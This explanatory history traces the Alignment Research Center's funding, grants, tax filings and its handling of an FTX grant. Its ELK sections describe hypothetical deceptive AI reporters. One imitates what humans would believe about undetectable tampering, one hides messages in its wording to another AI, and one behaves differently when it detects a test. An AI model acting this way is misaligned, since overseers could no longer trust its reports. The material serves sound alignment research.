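# How the Alignment Research Center's theory program was funded, from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

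## The Alignment Research Center and the funders of alignment theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that looks for mathematical ways to tell what a neural network is doing and whether people can trust it. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021. ARC sells no product and relies on grants and donations, so its research has depended from the start on whether a few philanthropists and their advisers thought it was worth funding.

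Christiano earned a PhD in statistical learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley, then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to *Paul Christiano*, his short biography on the site of MATS, a training program for safety researchers. At OpenAI he was also one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. He left at the end of January 2021. When he announced ARC three months later, he was its only member and had not yet decided how to hire, so an early donor was in effect backing one researcher with a strong record and his judgment about which problems mattered. He thought there was a good chance that theory would bring large improvements in alignment within a few years.

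The theory team stayed small. *ARC is hiring!*, a notice the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in early 2022, lists two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, who hoped to add one or two people. ARC's current staff list has five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. In between, ARC was much larger for a while because it also housed a team that tested AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. That team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Christiano went to work on AI safety for the US government in April 2024 and returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026.

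Theory on this scale is cheap. The 2022 notice listed pay of $150,000 to $400,000 a year for researchers, so a five-person team would earn between $750,000 and $2 million a year. Pay is probably most of the cost, since so much of the work is done on paper.

### The question behind the theory

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a neural network rather than writing its instructions line by line. They adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on the training tasks, and many different inner workings could produce the same scores. ARC's researchers expect that current methods, scaled up far enough, would lead to severe misalignment. They grant that practitioners may adapt before anything terrible happens, but would rather have scalable methods ready in advance.

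All of ARC's theory stems from the question of whether people can learn what a model knows, or why it acts as it does, without trusting its answers. A model that reports the truth and a model that reports whatever its trainers will reward can give identical answers as long as the trainers can check them, so ARC looks for the difference in the computation that produced the answers.

ARC began with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the answer. Its researchers then turned to heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate of a quantity, step by step, without proving it, and tried to use them to explain why a network behaves as it does. In 2026 they have the narrower goal of estimating properties of a network's outputs better than by running it on many random inputs and averaging.

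The researchers' method can make their progress hard for donors to judge. Someone proposes a training algorithm, and the others look for any plausible story in which it eventually fails. If they find one, they drop the algorithm, usually without writing any code. This lets them go through many ideas quickly, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that they may miss strategies that would succeed because of some structure that real models happen to have. A donor who checks on the work after a year may find mainly a list of failed proposals, which could be real progress or a sign that the problem is too hard.

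### Who pays for it

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety was called Open Philanthropy for most of this period and became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and has funded AI safety since 2015. Like a conventional large foundation, it has paid program officers who study a field, look for organizations to support and recommend grants.

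Good Ventures pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the same grant can appear on both organizations' sites. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes a grant of $1,250,000 in almost the same words as Open Philanthropy's listing. Both listings refer to one grant, so adding them together would count it twice.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects applications and organizes their evaluation, while donors, chiefly Tallinn, supply the money. The evaluators are independent, and their membership changes regularly. Tallinn publishes his priorities to guide them, but they can recommend applications outside those priorities and sometimes do. SFF combines their opinions by a formal procedure. It began in 2019 with about $2 million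 that had originally come from Tallinn. Its main round in 2026 is expected to distribute $63.64 million, and Moskovitz now appears alongside Tallinn as a source of many of the grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a regranting fund, which pools gifts from many donors and lets a few managers decide where the money goes. It operated from 2017 as part of EA Funds, a set of funds that grew out of effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct charity by its estimated impact. Its grants were mostly small. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' report on one payout, *July 2021*, lists 18 grantees and a total of $982,469, or about $55,000 each. The managers spent most of their working time on other work, such as research or running organizations. They decided in 2026 to close the fund, and that August EA Funds launched a successor with full-time managers, the Transformative AI Fund.

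The FTX Future Fund, whose grantees included ARC, lasted about nine months. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At its launch in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year (Fortune, 2022), a much larger scale than the LTFF's. FTX collapsed that November. In *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, Reynolds (2022) described the open letter in which the fund's staff resigned, dismayed at what would happen to grants they had already committed.

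Individual donors may also give to ARC, directly or through an intermediary. They don't have to explain their donations, and most leave little record of them.

These funders shared money and people. The LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021, according to Bergal and colleagues, so some of its pooled money was his. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund, had earlier advised the LTFF. Moskovitz's wealth reaches AI safety groups through Good Ventures and, since 2026, through SFF. If three of these funders supported the same organization, their support would not amount to three independent opinions of its work.

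### General support

Most of the grants in this history are for general support, so the recipient may spend the money on any of its work and owes no particular deliverable. A restricted grant must be spent on a named project or team. SFF lists almost all of its recommended grants as general support, including its 2024 grant to ARC.

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 to ARC, enough to pay one researcher in the middle of ARC's salary range for about a year. The three-sentence public notice gives the amount, describes ARC as working on alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and scale to future systems, and places the grant in the foundation's program on risks from advanced AI. It lists no milestones and does not explain why Open Philanthropy chose ARC or settled on that amount. The staff may well have written a longer assessment for internal use.

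There is a decent case for funding theory this way. Researchers who expect to discard most of their ideas can't sensibly promise which one they will be working on in eighteen months, and a contract full of milestones would push them toward problems with predictable answers. The drawback is that the funder has no agreed standard for judging the results. General support also makes the money harder to trace. When ARC ran both a theory program and a model-testing team, unrestricted money could go to either, and the grant notice doesn't show which.

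### What a tax return reveals

The other main source is Form 990, the public return that most US charities must file every year with the Internal Revenue Service. It lists the charity's income, spending and assets, gives the names and pay of its officers and best-paid employees, and describes its main programs.

ARC's tax return for 2023 is a fair example of what outsiders can learn about its funding. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile by a company that compiles such filings, lists income of $10,043,597, all but $54 of it from contributions, spending of $6,272,135, and 28 employees. These figures cover the theorists and the model testers together. The program descriptions separate the two groups' work. On the theory side, ARC hired two staff, hosted five visiting researchers and ran an international prize contest on a mathematical problem about completing matrices. A charity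 also has to report spending for each of its largest programs. But income, assets and shared overheads are reported only for the whole organization, so nobody can work out from them how much money came in for theory.

Donors' names are the bigger gap in the public record. A charity reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy usually omits their names. Foundations and grantmaking charities have to list their recipients in their own returns, which is how a profile like Cause IQ's can name Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and Effective Ventures Foundation USA among ARC's funders. People who give from personal accounts file no such list, so the record may make ARC look more dependent on institutions than it was.

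An institution named as a funder may only have passed the money along. SFF's donors often give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a larger charity from which the donor recommends gifts. Tax filings then list that charity, even though Tallinn or another donor chose the recipient.

The tax returns also arrive late. ARC filed its 2023 return on November 15, 2024, ten and a half months after the year ended, so a funder deciding on a grant in the meantime would have had to ask ARC for its figures.

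### Judging work that is hard to measure

Results are easier to measure in another cause Open Philanthropy supports, reducing lead exposure. After researchers found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Funders of alignment theory, including ARC's, want to lower the chance of a disaster involving AI systems that don't exist yet, and no survey will measure that. Coefficient Giving describes a general approach for final goals that are too hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from bioterrorism. Its staff rely less on formal cost-effectiveness estimates for each grant, and instead set intermediate goals, make qualitative comparisons and rank the candidates against one another.

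Results also don't quickly show whether a grant was a good one. When Christiano returned in 2026, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A funder who accepted that estimate should expect the project to fail but might still be right to pay for it, so failure would be weak evidence against the grant.

Outsiders can check some theoretical work. A competent mathematician can verify a proof, and the success of ARC's recent attempts to beat random sampling can be measured numerically. But the mathematician can't as easily verify whether the theorem brings anyone closer to a trustworthy AI system, which is what the funder is paying for.

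So funders fall back on a researcher's record or on other researchers' opinions of the work. The LTFF built its whole method on such judgments, relying on managers who did similar work themselves. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers' announcement of the closure, explains that they didn't hand the name to a new team because the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement." It also warns that full-time grantmakers rarely have a deep understanding of any technical area unless they worked in it for years beforehand.

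Donors to such a fund have the same problem and are one step further from the research. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page of advice for donors, recommends pooled funds with specialist managers because impact in this field is hard to measure. Giving What We Can examined the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it. It does not rely on the successor fund, largely because different people now run it.

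A drawback of relying on people who understand the work is that, in a field this small, they are likely to know the applicants and may have worked with them. One reader of the LTFF's announcement commented that they expected many of the final grants to go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding them. ARC had ties of this sort too. Cause IQ lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as a past unpaid treasurer of ARC, though the listing does not show whether he had any part in the foundation's decisions about ARC.

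## 2021 to early 2022: the first money and eliciting latent knowledge

ARC raised $475,650 in 2021, its first year, and its tax return shows net assets of $322,298 at the end of December. If it started from nothing, it spent only about $153,000, which is very little even for a tiny research organization in Berkeley. Christiano may have worked without pay, since Cause IQ lists his compensation as zero in a later return. If so, ARC's costs would have been mostly pay for one other researcher for part of the year, perhaps an intern, and overheads.

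It isn't clear who gave the money. Christiano named no funder when he announced ARC in April 2021. That December, a commenter on *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* asked where the funding came from and suggested Open Philanthropy, but nobody replied. The guess was probably wrong for 2021, because Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to ARC, both from 2022. The money could have come from individual donors, another fund or Christiano himself, and the tax return doesn't show which.

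The donors, whoever they were, could have read Christiano's view of the odds in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread he ran over two days that spring. He thought it about 50-50 that someone could develop an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work for aligning powerful machine learning systems. He said that most people in his community doubted it but were still excited for him to try, and a donor could easily have felt the same way. If he found such an algorithm, he planned to publish it, demonstrate its value and advise AI companies on using it.

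He expected to hire about two researchers in 2021 and, if things went well, to double the staff every year or two. He also said that doing some theory might change his mind about how promising it was, and that he might then make the first hires in another area. So a donor in mid-2021 couldn't be sure the money would fund theory, let alone work on a particular problem. By December, though, ARC had two researchers and had settled on a problem.

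### The diamond in the vault

That month Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. It's long and fairly technical, but most of it builds on one example. Karnofsky (2022) condensed that example for a wider audience in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*.

A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors, locks and traps. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't understand most of the machinery, so an AI system operates the vault. One part of the system, a neural network called the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to a person, with the diamond still in place at the end.

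The search may choose a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show unless something in its internal activity represented the tampering. The "latent knowledge" of the title is information like this, which the network uses to make its predictions but which doesn't appear in them.

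To get this information, the developers add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still there. Because people don't know the right answers in the hard cases, the developers can train the reporter only on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone who studies the video and the actions can tell what happened. Some of these cases include tampering, but only clumsy tampering that people notice. The developers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones truthfully.

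The report describes two reporters that training might produce. A direct translator works out from the predictor's internal activity what happened to the diamond, and says so. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?":

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
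|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | It is there | No | Yes |

The training data can include the situations in the first three rows, where both reporters get a perfect score. The reporters differ only in the last row, which nobody can label correctly because nobody knows the diamond is missing. Adding more easy cases wouldn't help. If people mislabel some of the easy cases, the human simulator will score better than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

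In the vault example, ELK is the problem of changing the training so that it produces the direct translator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu limited it to straightforward questions that have an unambiguous answer the model knows. Even so, Karnofsky pointed out that a solution would expose many other problems, because people could ask a reliably honest AI whether they had failed to notice anything that would change their minds. He also said it wasn't clear how much the difficulty would matter in practice. He worried that it would be hard to notice through experiments, since successful deception looks the same as honesty to the people running them.

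### Proposals and counterexamples

The report presents ARC's usual method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes ways to train the reporter, and the breaker describes situations in which that training would produce a reporter that gives false answers. These situations must be plausible but needn't be likely.

Most of the builder's moves in the report add a penalty to the loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss becomes the reporter's errors on the easy cases plus the penalty. The direct translator and the human simulator both make no errors on those cases, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

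To make the counterexamples precise, the breaker usually supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts whose arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. The two nets differ, and the predictor's may be vastly larger, with no single part that corresponds to a diamond or a camera. A direct translator has to map one net onto the other, while a human simulator only has to carry over the video and reason about it as a person would. That person is assumed to have AI assistants to run experiments and check arguments, so offering more such help doesn't automatically defeat the breaker. The assistants have a limited computing budget, and the breaker assumes that the predictor has learned some things that people can't discover within it.

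The builder might start by penalizing complicated reporters, hoping that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker answers that the predictor's concepts could be so unlike human ones that a translation between them takes more space to write down than a model of a human, which would make the human simulator the simpler reporter.

Next the builder could penalize reporters that need a lot of computation. But finding the true answer might require examining a fixed share of an enormous predictor, while a human simulator needs only quick reasoning in the smaller human net. In that case, the penalty would again favor the simulator.

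A cleverer penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator depends on what the camera will show, which in turn depends on what happens in the room, so it should have to read later, or "downstream", parts of the computation. The builder therefore penalizes reporters for relying on those parts. The breaker replies that, at least in some situations, the predictor might compute what people will mistakenly believe before it computes the truth. The simulator could then read the earlier parts and receive the smaller penalty.

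In the report, the Alignment Research Center also suggests penalizing a reporter that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator relies on little more than the video, so it should work with almost any predictor, whereas a direct translator depends on how its particular predictor stores knowledge. The center found a counterexample to this proposal, a reporter that first tests whether it is connected to its usual predictor. It simulates a human when it is and answers inconsistently otherwise, so it escapes the penalty.

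None of these arguments required an experiment, which the Alignment Research Center said was "virtually always" the case. A month in which its researchers proposed five penalties and showed that all five failed counted as progress, because any later proposal would have to hold up against the same five arguments.

Karnofsky thought the method was a strength. He worried that, in alignment theory generally, a researcher could easily spend years writing down insights that only seem important, because they get no feedback to correct them. ARC's researchers could at least expect a definite result every day, either a new proposal or a new counterexample.

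One reader of ARC's work thought it was a mistake to require a method that works for every possible model. The reader argued that training data always leaves open many possible models, so any solution has to assume something about how the model is built. In the reader's view, ARC's standard ruled out such assumptions, and with them the most promising solutions. Xu's answer to the general question was that ARC would keep trying to solve the whole problem until it found a counterexample that seemed to show a fundamental reason why nobody could.

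The disagreement matters to funders because a careful reader can check that a proposal fails in the situation the breaker describes, but it's much harder to check whether real networks could ever be like that. The breaker's assumptions are strong. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine of them, including mismatches between the two nets that can be "arbitrarily severe" and tampering that no later action would ever reveal. ARC acknowledged that such situations might or might not come up in practice.

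### Paying other people to play

In January 2022 ARC invited the public to submit proposals for ELK, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A proposal could qualify without solving ELK if it survived all the existing counterexamples and ARC had to come up with a new one to defeat it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

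The contest was partly training. ARC wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it encouraged them to ask "dumb" questions. According to Karnofsky, the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He warned readers that they would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

ARC received 197 proposals by the mid-February deadline. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC had also given four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals. That money was apparently on top of the $274,000, since three of the four payments were below the contest's minimum prize.

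Sam Marks won the largest award in the first round, $20,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. ARC would also have given Karnofsky $15,000, but he sat on its board, so he couldn't receive a prize.

The winning entries show what ARC was paying for better than the totals do. Many entrants proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal activity. A true description of the vault should help with that, but a reporter could also hide information in its choice of words, so that different phrasings of "the diamond is safe" meant different things to the other AI. Its answers could then be very useful and still be false. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so proposals vulnerable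 to it got only honorable mentions.

Some entrants anticipated this problem and restricted the reporter to a few possible answers, or checked its answers against one another so that it couldn't make them up independently. To break these proposals, ARC had to make an extra assumption, that the reporter could hide its message in details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. An entrant could avoid asking about obviously irrelevant details, but whenever tampering is possible, the camera also leaves more natural details uncertain. ARC considered the extra assumption substantial and awarded prizes to the proposals it couldn't break without it.

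Another group of proposals relied on the fact that the truth often changes gradually. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator would give almost identical answers for both. A human simulator would say the diamond was gone on the ninth attempt and safe on the tenth. So the developers could penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal activity has changed only a little.

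ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" is a small change to a sentence but can completely change the situation it describes. With a predictor like that, the direct translator would change its answers abruptly and might be penalized more than the simulator. ARC said it hadn't found a definition of gradual change that avoided the problem.

Other entrants wanted to begin with a predictor so simple that telling the truth is the easiest way to answer questions about it. Developers would then make the predictor more capable in small steps and penalize large changes to the reporter. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly expect a system that learns honesty early to stay honest, because each update is small. ARC answered that a predictor could at some point begin to use a new way of modelling the world, even if it gave the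 new model little weight at first. The reporter would suddenly need a new translation, and it might be easier to add a human simulator for the new part. The reporter would then tell the truth about some things and imitate people about others.

ARC was less sure of some of its other counterexamples. Several entrants suggested compressing the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it, to remove whatever a human simulator would need. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that itself works by simulating a human, but ARC conceded that it wasn't clear this was computationally feasible.

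Judging wasn't always straightforward either. In the comments on the results, one entrant argued that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. The researcher who replied had been discussing a different submission by the same person. After a long exchange, the researcher agreed that the idea looked more promising than similar ones, sketched a new counterexample and said it still needed more thought. A program officer at a foundation would have had little chance of checking many proposals if a judge and an entrant needed that long to work out whether one had failed.

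ARC spent $274,000 on the contest. It said that the number and quality of the entries surprised it, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most of them explored approaches its researchers had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The two researchers may have already covered most of the sensible approaches, or people who read the same report may tend to have the same ideas. I don't think we can tell which from the contest.

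ARC also admitted that it made fuzzy judgment calls and applied somewhat different standards in the two halves of the contest, which it didn't have time to correct.

The contest's awards came to 58% of what ARC raised in 2021 and 85% of its net assets at the end of that year. Paying them from those assets would have left about $48,000, enough to pay one researcher at the bottom of ARC's pay range for just under four months. ARC was trying to hire at the time, so it presumably had more money by then or was confident of getting it.

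The source of the prize money is unknown, and the announcement names no sponsor. Bergal lists a $72,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in July 2022 for a research and networking retreat for the contest's winners.

### Open Philanthropy's first grant

Open Philanthropy made a $265,000 grant for general support in March 2022, just after the contest closed. The grant was $9,000 less than the contest awards, but the similar amounts are the only evidence that it was meant to cover the prizes.

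Open Philanthropy's notice comes closest to giving a reason for the funding in a sentence about strategies that industry could adopt today and scale to future systems. That sentence closely follows ARC's own mission statement, which Cause IQ reproduces in its profile of ARC. The notice doesn't mention ELK, although the ELK report had been out for three months and was the best available guide to what ARC would do with the money.

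Karnofsky's post from that January may help explain why the grant was fairly small. He wrote that plenty of funding and talent was available for reducing the risks from AI, but that it was hard to achieve much by giving money while it was so unclear how difficult alignment would be and what kind of well-defined research could help. He was "a bit desperate" for ARC to make good hires. With two researchers, ARC may not have been able to use much more money, though Open Philanthropy hasn't given that as its reason.

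### What became of ELK

The report had predicted significant progress within a year, toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. When the contest results came out, Xu thought ARC was on track. He and his colleagues had spent about nine months on ELK and had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but they hadn't run into anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at maybe one in three. He said ARC would probably keep going until its basic intuitions turned out to be wrong or it had worked for a long time (he didn't say how long) without tangible progress.

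ARC didn't find a solution that year. By late 2022 its researchers had turned to heuristic arguments, and ARC described the open problem in its new paper on them as central to its approach to ELK. In a later notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it still referred applicants to the ELK report for the theory team's overall agenda, but explained that the team had mostly concentrated on a single approach for the previous year or so.

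The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that some of the original approaches in the rest of the ELK report are loosely related to the newer work on heuristic explanations, but that most are alternatives ARC is "no longer pursuing." It doesn't name the ones ARC dropped, but they presumably include the penalties on complexity and computing time, which play no part in the later projects it describes. It lists ELK itself as one of the problems that heuristic explanations might eventually help to solve, along with keeping a model aligned in situations it didn't encounter in training.

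## 2022 to 2024: the FTX grant, its replacement and its return

In 2022, as its researchers were turning from ELK to heuristic arguments, ARC accepted $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses. The grant was nearly five times the size of Open Philanthropy's that March and about eight times what ARC had spent in 2021. ARC decided to return the money before the end of the year.

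The FTX Future Fund, the part of the foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, opened in February 2022. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), which was summarizing a Reuters report. The average was about $500,000, so ARC's grant was well above the usual size. The fund was making more than 50 grants and investments a month, and at that pace it can't have studied many proposals for long. It may not have needed to in this case, since Christiano was well known in the field and anyone could read the ELK report. In its account of the grant, ARC gives no purpose and dates it only to "earlier in 2022," which matters for the legal position.

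The fund's staff resigned on November 10, according to Reynolds, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund. Federal prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

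Grantees still waiting for their money had to look for other funding, but ARC had already received its grant and had to decide whether to keep it.

### ARC's reasons

In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it intended to return $1.25 million because the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were "happy to fill our funding gap." It would set the money aside until the bankruptcy proceedings made clear how to return it responsibly.

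ARC said it might change its decision to return the grant if unexpected revelations changed the situation, for example if FTX's customers and creditors got all their money back. It thought the moral question was more complex for organizations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they wouldn't have started without FTX, and that had worse prospects of raising more.

Only the claim about ownership is a reason to give the money back. The others explain why ARC could afford to. This makes ARC's allowance for poorer organizations a little awkward, because spending someone else's money doesn't normally cancel the debt. ARC seems to have thought that an innocent recipient's obligation weakens as repayment gets harder, which is reasonable, but ARC didn't argue for it in the statement. ARC also didn't use the allowance itself, and promised to return the full grant even though it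 had spent some of it.

### What a court could have ordered

When a company goes bankrupt, the estate that manages its remaining property can sometimes recover money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. A few days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts as Molly, explained the two main kinds of clawback claim in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

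A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant since about August 11, 2022. It's meant to stop a failing company from paying favored creditors and leaving others short. A fraudulent conveyance claim covers payments made in the two years before the filing, and some state laws extend that period. Despite the name, the estate can win this kind of claim against a recipient who knew nothing about any fraud. The estate may only have to show that the company was insolvent when it paid and that it received much less in return than it paid. A charity is in a weak position on the question of what the company received, since a donor gets back little or nothing that creditors could sell.

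The estate could at least have tried a fraudulent conveyance claim against ARC whichever month of 2022 the grant arrived, because the whole year fell within the two-year period. If the grant arrived after early August, a preference claim was also possible.

Nobody could say how likely either was to succeed. Molly expected the estate to ask for some or all of the money it had paid in the last 90 days. One reader replied that lawyers had called preference claims "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another pointed out that both could be right, because demand letters are cheap and the estate's lawyers might send them even if they doubted they would win in court.

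So ARC was right to treat the law as unsettled. It also had an unstated practical reason not to spend the grant. If it had spent the money and then lost in court, it would have had to repay the $1.25 million from other donors' gifts.

### The argument over giving money back

Many grantees were asking what they owed, and some were individuals who had already spent the money on living expenses. On November 12, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, told them that they owed nothing if they had done the work. He thought people who had sold FTX some good for the world were in the same position as its electricity supplier, which nobody expects to return what FTX paid for power.

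He also applied this to grantees who were still going to do the work. He thought those who could no longer do it might return some of the money once it was clear that it would reach FTX's customers, but should keep enough to live on while they looked for a job. He was mainly worried that conscientious people would harm themselves out of guilt.

Yudkowsky accepted one argument for repayment. Bankman-Fried had said he was making money to give it away. If good causes keep the proceeds of a fraud like that, the next person tempted to steal for charity has some reason to think it will work. But Yudkowsky thought that people who would suffer from repaying should leave it to someone who could afford it.

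By his main argument, ARC could have kept the grant because it was still going to do the research. But ARC wasn't facing hardship, and without that the comparison with the electricity company looks weaker. The company earns its payment by supplying power, whereas a general support grant buys no particular service. It's therefore hard to say when ARC would have earned the $1.25 million, especially the part it hadn't begun to spend. ARC could also afford to act on the argument about discouraging the next fraud.

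*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, by a self-described outsider to effective altruism, called for repayment. The writer thought Yudkowsky had dealt with money already spent, but that the community still had no clear position on the simpler case of unspent money. If FTX had never paid a particular grant, the cash would have gone to its creditors, so the writer argued that any unspent money should go to them, however much good the grantee might do with it.

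The writer also argued, on grounds of reputation, that innocently benefiting from a fraud is hard to explain, but much easier if you can say you returned all the money you hadn't spent.

ARC's statement fits this position closely. One person who replied agreed that grantees should avoid spending FTX money if they could, but worried that much of what the estate recovered would go to lawyers, institutional investors or the government of the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. The same commenter suspected that only part of what the Future Fund gave away was stolen, in which case it might be fair for each grantee to return a fraction, such as 20%. The writer answered that FTX's customers hadn't asked grantees to decide whether the legal fees were reasonable, and that grantees should go along with the court.

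One reader had seen reports that the large grants came early in the year, before cryptocurrency prices crashed that May. FTX may still have been solvent at the time of those grants, which would make it less obvious that the money belonged to customers. The writer replied that FTX had probably mixed customers' deposits with its own money from the beginning, but another commenter thought that deposits had been safe until 2022. ARC hasn't given the month of its grant, so it's impossible to say how much this objection applies to it.

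Even the meaning of "unspent" was unclear. An organization that had $3 million, received $1 million from FTX and spent $2 million over the next year could claim to have spent all of the FTX money, none of it or half. The commenter who raised this leaned toward half but noticed that the answer might change if calculated month by month. ARC avoided the problem by promising to return the whole grant.

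*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* suggested that grantees contact FTX's new chief executive to say they were setting funds aside. Yudkowsky posted a warning in capital letters that this was probably very bad legal advice and that nobody should take such advice from people who weren't lawyers. The writer copied the warning to the top of the post and withdrew the suggestion. According to a list of questions and answers that circulated on the same forum, one danger was that a grantee who returned the money outside the proper legal channels might have to pay it a second time.

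ARC avoided this risk by announcing what it meant to do, then keeping the money and waiting. An organization that shared ARC's moral view but acted on it immediately could have lost $2.5 million.

### The money that arrived around the same time

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,250,000 over two years, the same amount ARC had received from FTX. FTX doesn't appear in the public notice, which describes the grant only as following Open Philanthropy's support that March.

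The grant's timing was unusual, because Karnofsky had just announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments in its longtermist areas, which included AI risk, for about a month. Open Philanthropy expected to fund a smaller share of applicants, since it would have many more of them with the FTX Foundation gone and its own funds had shrunk with the stock market. It made exceptions to the pause for urgent requests and for money that "core grantees" needed to avoid costly disruption.

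On November 16, Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups affected by the collapse. ARC was eligible because *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* allowed applications from people who had received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for creditors or depositors.

Open Philanthropy therefore most likely replaced the FTX grant dollar for dollar, which would also explain how ARC could be so confident about its other supporters. This is still an inference, because Good Ventures, which paid the grant, dates the award only to November 2022. Open Philanthropy could have decided on it before FTX collapsed, and two funders could have separately chosen a figure as round as $1.25 million. Good Ventures' tax returns record the payment under 2023 as being for research related to AI alignment, which would describe ARC's work whether or not the grant replaced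 FTX's.

Even if the grant was a replacement, its approval wasn't automatic. Open Philanthropy said it would judge these applications by the same standard as any others, and expected to turn down some of them, possibly a sizeable fraction. It would also give some weight to stability, so a group with staff to pay may have had an advantage over a new project. The approval suggests that the foundation still thought ARC's work was among the better uses of its money, at a time when it had less to spend. It is stronger evidence of this than the March grant, but it doesn't show what the staff thought of the theory in particular.

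ARC's 2022 tax return shows that Karnofsky was its treasurer in the year Open Philanthropy made both grants, so he would presumably have known about the gap in ARC's funding without reading an application.

If Open Philanthropy replaced the grant, ARC would have given up little by returning it, and whichever projects the foundation would otherwise have funded would have lost the money instead. One commenter in the November debate had wondered about this. Open Philanthropy bore little blame for FTX, but it was the obvious funder to ask for replacement money when grantees wanted to return their FTX grants.

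Jaan Tallinn's support was larger. In the second round of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he give ARC $2,179,000 for general support. This was the largest of the round's 28 recommendations, more than double the next largest, and 23% of the total of about $9.5 million. The fund's list doesn't date the decision, so it is unclear whether the evaluators knew that ARC was about to lose the FTX money. Either way, the grant made the loss much easier for ARC to manage.

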